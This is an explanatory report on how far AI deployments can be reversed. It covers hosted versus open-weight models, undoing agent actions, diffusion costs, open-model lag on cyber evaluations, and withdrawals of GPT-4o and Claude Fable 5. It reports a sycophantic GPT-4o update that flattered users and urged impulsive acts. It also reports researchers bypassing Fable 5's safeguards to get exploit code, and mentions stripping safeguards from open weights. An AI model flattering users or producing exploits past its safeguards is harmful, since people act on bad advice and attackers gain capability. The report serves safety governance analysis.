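# Reversibility of AI deployment and its implications for safety governance

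## What it means to reverse an AI deployment

A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can switch it off for everyone in an afternoon, because nobody outside the company has a copy. If the company had published the model for download, thousands of copies would remain on computers belonging to people it doesn't know, who could keep running them after it switched off its own servers.

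What sits on those disks is the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. A hosted model is one that users reach only through its provider's servers, so that the provider can cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Both are forms of deployment, which means making a model or system available for use, inside a company or outside it. (People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers of such models hold back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out.)

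Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer hosting a closed model can publish it later, but cannot close a model it has already published. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models itself and so has reasons to play down this point.

### Four objects of reversal

Reversing an AI deployment can mean withdrawing access to the model, ending others' possession of its weights, undoing the effects of its actions, or undoing the habits and institutions that people have built around it. Succeeding at one of these may not help with the others.

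Reversing access would mean that people could no longer use the model, as before its release. Ending access to a released model or version is called withdrawal, and it is easier for a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes steps short of a shutdown, such as blocking particular users, filtering outputs or forbidding high-stakes uses. A provider can also perform a rollback, which restores the previous version of the model.

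Reversing possession of the weights is much harder. Every copy outside the developer's hands would have to be deleted, and nobody has a way of doing that. Sites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing. The developer can publish a corrected version, but downstream users have to choose to install it, whereas the operator of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

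A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while its weights stay secret. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) puts leaked weights in the same class as published ones, because the developer has lost control of both. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Even someone who has the weights may not be able to use them, since the largest models need a lot of computing power and some expertise to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors.

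Reversing the effects of a model's actions is a separate matter again. It matters most with AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. A successful reversal would restore the files, accounts and permissions that the agent changed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small company in Singapore, gives three requirements for doing this exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. No backup can meet the last requirement, because deleting a message from the server does not make its readers forget it.

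Even when all of this holds, "the earlier state" can be the wrong target. Suppose an agent damages a shared document at nine o'clock, a colleague adds two pages at ten, and someone restores the eight o'clock copy at eleven. The restore removes the two pages along with the damage. In controlled tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a whole file brought back the original contents exactly but erased the legitimate work that came later. People usually want the document as it would have been without the agent, and no backup contains that version.

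Deployment also changes habits and institutions. After a year with a model, its customers may have written software that calls it, dropped their old procedures and moved the staff who knew them to other jobs. Reversing these changes would mean restoring customers' ability to manage without the model, by bringing back the procedures and the people or finding substitutes. Withdrawing the model does none of this and may only then reveal how much they relied on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in certain industries, lead to loss of life. They want developers to arrange fallback systems in advance, especially where safety depends on the service.

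### Stopping, compensating and restoring

When people describe an AI deployment as undone, it has often only been stopped. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm through that provider's service, but the effects it has already had remain. A compensating action goes further by offsetting an effect without erasing it. Restoration brings back the earlier state.

When an AI agent books a customer on the wrong flight, switching the agent off prevents it from making more wrong bookings, and a refund compensates the customer for this one. If the airline cancels the ticket within the hour and the right flight still has a seat at the same price, she is back roughly where she started. But if she discovers the mistake at the airport and misses her brother's wedding, the refund still compensates her, but plainly not enough.

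For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the existence of a "refund" or "delete" command as proof that the remaining damage is small. Someone has to specify what the compensation costs and how much remaining damage is acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish reversibility from severity, because an action that someone can compensate for later may do serious harm in the meantime. No independent reviewer has checked their draft ratings of particular software tools, but these distinctions do not depend on the ratings.

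### Withdrawing the release and repairing the harm

Whether anyone can withdraw a release is a separate question from whether anyone can repair the harm it did, and all four combinations of answers are possible. "Repair" here means restoration, or compensation that leaves the injured person about as well off as before. The cases in the table are invented.

| | Someone can repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
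|---|---|---|
| The provider can withdraw the release | A hosted shopping assistant places duplicate orders. The provider rolls back to the previous version, and the shop cancels the orders and returns the money. | An agent running on a hosted model emails a clinic's patient records to strangers. The provider withdraws the model the same day, but the strangers have read the records. |
| Nobody can withdraw the release | An open-weight model writes the same security flaw into many programs. Programmers find and fix the flaw before anyone exploits it, while copies of the model stay in circulation. | Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to help attack a hospital's computers. Patients die. |

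People tend to forget cases like the clinic, where the provider kept full control of the model and used that control promptly but could not restore the patients' privacy. In the opposite case, the flawed open-weight model, nobody can take back the release, but it may lead only to harms that people can repair. Bengio and colleagues allow that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

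The clinic example also helps separate three ways of judging whether an AI system is safe. The first is output-level correctness, where a reviewer judges whether each answer or action is accurate and permitted. Here, the reviewer would check whether the records were the right ones and whether the agent had permission to send them. The second is preference alignment, which means training a system to act as people want, usually from their comparisons of its outputs or from written principles. The hope is that an agent trained this way would not try to send the records to strangers. The third is preventing irreversible outcomes. A designer with this aim plans for the possibility that the permissions and the training are both faulty, and might therefore hold every outgoing message until a person has looked at it.

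### A matter of degree

An outcome is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or if restoring it would be too expensive or slow to be practical. The second condition matters more. A firm could in principle rehire every clerk it let go, and a hospital could return to paper, but doing so might cost too much or take too long.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, built this idea into his account of "corrigible" decisions, those that are easy to correct. As Croy (1996) reports in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little harm that they can undo quickly and at little expense. A provider may be able to switch a model off within a minute, but if it takes a year to notice what the model is doing to its users, the decision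 to release it was not very corrigible.

Reversing a deployment usually gets harder as use spreads. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and as they use it for more sensitive work. They mention two early withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's language model Galactica after three days. Neither was available long enough for anyone to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model when thousands of other products depend on it, a concern that two short-lived products can illustrate but hardly prove.

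Reversing a deployment usually becomes harder as use grows, but there are exceptions. A customer with a tested fallback may lose very little from a withdrawal, however many other customers there are. Regaining sole possession of the weights becomes much harder as soon as copies reach people whom the developer cannot trace, even if hardly anyone has run the model yet.

### The Collingridge dilemma

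Rising costs would be a smaller problem if people knew at the start what a technology would do, but Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they generally do not. Avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowing what they are and being able to change the technology. In what is known as the Collingridge dilemma, the technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

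Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but change had become very difficult. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies adapt to an existing one, so changing it means changing them too.

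Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping future options open (economists call the value of doing so "option value"). As Genus and Stirling explain in their 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he used "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where that cost is unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the decision turns out badly. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones, even though this sacrifices economies of scale.

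For AI, this advice favours hosting a model before releasing its weights. The provider can still withdraw a hosted model as evidence about its effects comes in, whereas a developer who publishes the weights on the first day gives up that power when it knows least. Staged release, in which a developer gives progressively larger groups access to a model, is an attempt to learn about the effects while changes are still easy to make. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, traces the dilemma to the way a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A small trial does not reproduce those conditions, which limits what staged release can reveal.

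Governments have a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who wait for conclusive data on the risks of AI may leave society exposed to serious harm, but if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. Rules can therefore become hard to reverse too, which complicates reading Collingridge as a simple argument for regulating early.

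Croy's objection is more basic. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so nobody could have said which way of developing the car was the most corrigible or how much extra it was worth paying for. Every decision closes some options and opens others. People want more *desirable* options, and identifying those takes the foresight that Collingridge said they lack. The certainty that some mistakes will happen doesn't justify paying a lot to correct them, since they may be rare or trivial. Croy notes that ignorance comes in degrees (the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the car in 1908) and makes a milder proposal, that developers should make sure some of the alternatives they pursue are corrigible, but not necessarily all.

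Part of Croy's objection does not hold for model weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall a published one, and people can know this without forecasting the model's effects on society. Collingridge made a similar general claim, that one can judge flexibility from the system itself without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. The rest of Croy's objection still holds. When a model is only hosted, outside researchers cannot study the weights, speakers of neglected languages cannot adapt the model for themselves, and users cannot run it on their own machines to keep their data private. Whether the power to withdraw a model justifies these losses depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, and judging that requires some ability to predict them.

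## How cheap copying and cheap use spread AI capabilities

The faster a model spreads, the less time its developer has to change course easily. That speed depends partly on how much the model costs to copy and run. Economists call the spread of a technology "diffusion". It includes both availability (who could use a capability) and adoption (who does), which have moved at very different speeds in AI.

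### From training to everyday work

The developer pays once for training, including chips, electricity, salaries and failed experiments. Copying the weights onto the machines that will run the model then costs almost nothing. Each request to the model, or call, uses a little electricity and a little time on an expensive chip. Finally, a firm integrates the model by writing software around it, working out how to check its answers and changing what its staff do.

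A simple sum covers everything except integration. If training costs F and each call costs c to run, then the average cost of a call, over n calls, is

average cost = F/n + c

Suppose that F is $100 million and c is one cent. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company's accounts.

| Number of calls (n) | Training cost per call (F/n) | Running cost per call (c) | Average cost per call |
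|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $0.01 | $100.01 |
| 100 million | $1 | $0.01 | $1.01 |
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| 1 trillion | $0.0001 | $0.01 | $0.0101 |

The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more call, is a cent in every row. A provider that charges two cents has to sell ten billion calls before it recovers what it spent on training, so it has good reason to want a great many users soon. Someone who downloads the weights never pays F at all. Their first call costs about a cent. (A small operator probably pays somewhat more, because its chips sit idle for part of the day.)

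A developer can also raise F to lower c, for instance by training a smaller model for much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more computing power in training cuts the cost of each run tenfold. If ten times were enough, the developer in the table would spend $1 billion on training to reduce the cost of a call to a tenth of a cent, and the savings would exceed the extra training cost after 100 billion calls. A developer who expects a model to be very popular therefore has a reason to make it cheap to run, and anyone who later obtains the weights gets the low running costs without paying for the training.

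Each call to an AI model uses little energy, but the calls add up. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy per output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours. A thousand-token answer would then use at most two watt-hours, about what a ten-watt bulb uses in twelve minutes. A single training run for a leading model may use tens of gigawatt-hours. Yet according to estimates cited in the paper, running models rather than training them took 60–70% of AI's electricity in 2024, up from about a third in 2023.

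### Copying the weights

If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each is stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person every 2.2 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 in less than a day.

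Real models can be larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, copying it over the same connection would take a little over six hours. Moonshot has published the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute them, with extra conditions for some large commercial users.

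Governments control nuclear reactors and drugs largely at the points where somebody has to build, make or prescribe something. A utility that wants a second reactor needs another site, another licence, years of construction and another trained crew. Drugs are more like AI, since a company may spend a fortune on the first pill and a few cents on the next. But a patient can't make a second pill from the first. Somebody has to make each one in a factory that inspectors can visit, and many drugs also need a doctor's prescription. Governments have no such point of control when somebody copies an AI model's file, but they do when somebody runs the model, because that takes chips and power.

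### Four routes

Hosted access is the quickest way for a capability to reach many people. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months, which Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes as years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Because OpenAI hosted ChatGPT, it could still have cut off every user's access.

Publishing a model's weights reaches fewer people at first, because most people don't have a machine that can run a large model. But other companies can host the model and sell access to it, even after the developer has closed its own service, so a user needs only an account with one of those companies.

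A rival can also copy much of what a hosted model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. At an illustrative price of one cent per call, a million answers would cost $10,000, compared with $100 million to train the teacher. This comparison makes distillation look somewhat better than it is, because the student must already be a fairly capable model and learns best the topics its developer's questions cover. A provider can limit the rate of requests and ban accounts it catches, but the developer keeps the answers it has already collected, and the student keeps working even if the provider later withdraws the teacher.

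Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the competition between developers depends on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven skills. That is a guess based on a pattern of test scores, and a developer could produce the same pattern by training its model harder on some subjects than on others.

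The fourth route is independent rediscovery, in which a second developer reaches the same capability on its own. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the WeirdML benchmark, finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight counterpart, followed four months later but did not fully catch up.

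The second developer has to pay for training again, but it pays less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives evidence that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, in both training and use. If the $100 million in the earlier example all went to computing power and nothing else changed, the same training would cost about $33 million a year later and $11 million the year after that. The second developer also benefits from knowing that the capability is possible. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous can therefore delay the spread of the capability, but the length of the delay depends on other developers.

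### Falling prices and a dearer frontier

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper differ by a factor of a hundred, mostly because researchers have measured different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the estimates with the fastest declines in 2025. It chose a level of performance on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. It then found each model that matched or beat that score at a lower price per token than any before it, and fitted a trend to those prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher and cost $0.12. The fitted trend for that level was a 40-fold fall each year. Across six benchmarks and many levels, the falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. In data from January 2024 onwards alone, the median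 was 200-fold.

These prices are per token, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they may write thousands of tokens before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included them by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. By this measure, the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate for the science questions was 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For a set of software engineering tasks, the study had so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

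Gundlach and colleagues also tried to explain the fall in price. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the science questions, the price of open-weight performance fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better methods. The overall price fell 5.3-fold a year, and the remaining factor of less than 1.2 may reflect shrinking profit margins on closed models. Better methods account for the largest part of the fall, and they don't disappear when a particular company raises its prices or shuts down.

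*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a newer estimate of the price decline that looks much slower. It finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year, and that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years. But an economy model in 2026 can do far more than one in 2020. Tracking prices within a market tier shows what customers pay. Gundlach and colleagues' measure holds performance fixed, so it is a better guide to how quickly people with less money become able to afford a particular capability.

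Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and write far more tokens per question. In their hypothetical example, the price of computation falls tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, so the bill rises tenfold. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising, the best capabilities may be limited to a smaller group of wealthy users.

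Scarce computing power also slows diffusion. The formula F/n + c applies only while the provider has spare chips. Once they are all busy, the provider can serve another call only by turning away another customer or building more capacity, and new data centres are slow to build. People who download the weights also need enough chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 35 of them, and few individuals own close to that many.

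They can rent, however, and a single job may cost very little. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on long simulated cyberattacks, it estimated that one run cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage of computing power can keep a person from running thousands of such attacks at once, but hardly from running one. It also doesn't keep a given capability out of reach for long. If the performance that cost $3,000 per task in 2024 became cheaper at the 5- to 10-fold annual rate, it would cost between $30 and $120 two years later.

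### How far open-weight models lag behind

Once a capability appears in a closed model, closed developers acting together can withdraw it roughly until it also appears in a model that anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate this gap at four months on average. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than it.

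The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Edwards and Emberson resampled them many times and recalculated the index. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat its rival in at least 5% of the resamples, a generous test. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than its rival's would have given a lag of six months. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a hobbyist's comparison on a different index, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

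The true lag is probably longer than these figures. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, though some of that difference may come from testers renting open models from hosts whose versions perform worse than the originals. Closed developers also keep some of their most capable models private, and outsiders can't measure a lag behind models they haven't seen. The lag also varies by skill. On a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

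For safety, a lag in a dangerous skill matters more than a lag in a general index. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

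That narrowing is hard to extrapolate because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its figures could not predict how soon an open-weight model would match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and its American counterpart, gave an early indication. It found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

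Kimi K3 had not caught up with the April models by July, but it did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result shows only that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it is inside. But many real networks are small and poorly defended, and one success in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal.

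On this evidence, a capability that first appears in a closed model will usually reach downloadable models in about four months to a year, and the price of using it will fall several-fold in the same period. The largest jumps in capability may take longer to spread. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare, which seems right.

### Why adoption is slower

Cheap copying has not been enough to get firms using AI almost everywhere. *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025), a Conversable Economist blog post that draws on the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, describes their use of AI as lower than readers might expect.

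Counting firms is a crude way to measure AI adoption, because a plumber with two employees counts as much as a bank. Still, only 4% of firms, on net, expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* That forecast leaves out firms that already use a little AI and will use much more.

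Individuals were the first to take up AI, and *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that they did so faster than people took up most technologies in history. But having tried a chatbot shows little about how much someone uses it. Narayanan reports in the lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology* that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are from 2024 and are surely too low now, but they show how widely two valid measures of adoption can differ.

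Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The paper compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. It separates invention, such as training a better model, from innovation, which turns the model into a useful product, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations take up the product. (Their "diffusion" is closer to what this report calls adoption.) A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, uses law firms as an example. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Persuading law firms to make the tool part of their work is diffusion, and most of the progress in generative AI so far has been in invention.

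Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades in most fields, for reasons that have little to do with the price of using a model. Prospect magazine describes two of these reasons. AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real hospital wards, and self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because roads present so many unusual situations. In both cases a mistake can kill someone, so an organisation has to test, insure and supervise the system, and sometimes wait for a regulator. A model that costs a tenth as much to run does not shorten these steps by much.

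*AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake and that organisations set limits on it, but objects that they use the point to play down how large AI's effects will be. The comparison with electricity also may not fully hold. A factory that switched from steam to electric motors had to rebuild its shop floor, whereas an office may get an AI assistant in a routine update to software it already uses, and its staff can start using it before anyone has decided on a policy. Light use therefore spreads quickly, but reorganising the office around the assistant still takes as long as office reorganisations usually do.

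Slow adoption protects against misuse less than it seems to, because someone who wants to break into a network can use a capability as soon as it is available, without a procurement department, staff training or a regulator's approval. How quickly organisations adopt AI matters much more for how dependent they become on it. A firm that has only tried a model can drop it next week, and at present there seem to be many more such firms than firms that have reorganised around one. Adoption is therefore slower than availability, and for most organisations it is still easier to undo.

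It is less certain that anyone will use this slack to find out how AI affects its users. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later companion to the essay, argues that social effects come from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted largely did not appear. Firms may spend years deciding whether to rely on a model, but a lonely person can start to rely on a chatbot in an evening, and surveys of businesses will not record it.

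## Withdrawing a model after release

Three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly a provider can withdraw or roll back a hosted model, and how much either step leaves in place.

### How a host takes a model back

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the provider's software decides which version of the model answers. Each version is a separate set of weights running on its own group of machines, and the provider usually keeps the older sets. To roll back, engineers load an earlier version onto spare machines and send it a small share of the requests. If it answers normally, they move the rest of the traffic over in steps, because a popular service runs on many machines and moving everything at once could crash it. They then shut down the newer version.

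The provider can also keep the model running but restrict what it does. The quickest way, which may take minutes, is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation. Engineers can also switch off a feature such as web browsing. Or they can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous, though a new classifier needs training and testing.

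To end all access to a model, the provider must stop accepting requests for it on its own website and in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Any cloud companies that resell the model must stop too. The provider normally keeps the weights, so it can reverse the withdrawal.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of its model GPT-4o, and it completed the rollout by Friday. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for four or five days.

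OpenAI explained the cause of the sycophancy in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One stage of training gives each of a model's answers a score that combines several measures of quality, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

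Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A small trial is supposed to reveal a fault before it affects many people, but here the fault was that the model pleased people too much, which made the trial look like a success.

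The rollback ended the flattery in new conversations, but it could not reverse any decisions people had already made with the model's encouragement, such as leaving a job or breaking with a relative. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had acted on such advice, and would have had great difficulty making one.

### Removing GPT-4o, returning it and retiring it

OpenAI upset some ChatGPT users in August 2025 by withdrawing GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August, the day it launched GPT-5, with no notice period, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Some users had built creative work around the old model's style, and others were attached to the model itself. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer credited GPT-4o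 with helping them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was again a standard option for all paying users, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Reversing the withdrawal took five days. Free users did not get the model back, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025).

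The week before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison relays an argument from Casey Fiesler, a professor who had discussed that statement, that a chatbot should be much more careful with people who ask it for life advice, but that losing it suddenly may be painful for someone who already relies on it. A provider may therefore have good reason to withdraw a model because of its effect on dependent users, even though an abrupt withdrawal may hurt those users most.

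OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI also said that in the months before the retirement it had given its newer models more warmth and more adjustable personalities, which should have made switching easier.

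Even this retirement was partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and that developers could still call it through the API. People could therefore keep talking to GPT-4o through other companies' apps after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government, rather than the provider, initiated the third withdrawal. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required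 an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

A provider can withdraw a model from only some users if it can tell them apart from the rest. The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

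The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied with the order but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the order gave outsiders no details of the government's concern to check that judgement against.

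The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the model slightly less useful than it was before the withdrawal.

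Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The gain was probably modest, because the shutdown lasted eighteen days and open models usually lag closed ones by four months or more.

The case is better evidence of how fast a model can be shut down than of how much a shutdown harms customers who depend on it. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for many firms to rebuild their work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the order had covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, it would have been much harder to obey the same evening.

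### What stays behind

After a provider withdraws a model, the model's answers remain in other people's documents, software and memories. Any student models that rivals have distilled from it also remain.

The provider may at least be able to find out how the model was used. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. With such records, a provider could look for harmful uses after a withdrawal and warn the people affected. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had somewhat hurt its relations with them. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines doesn't have these records.

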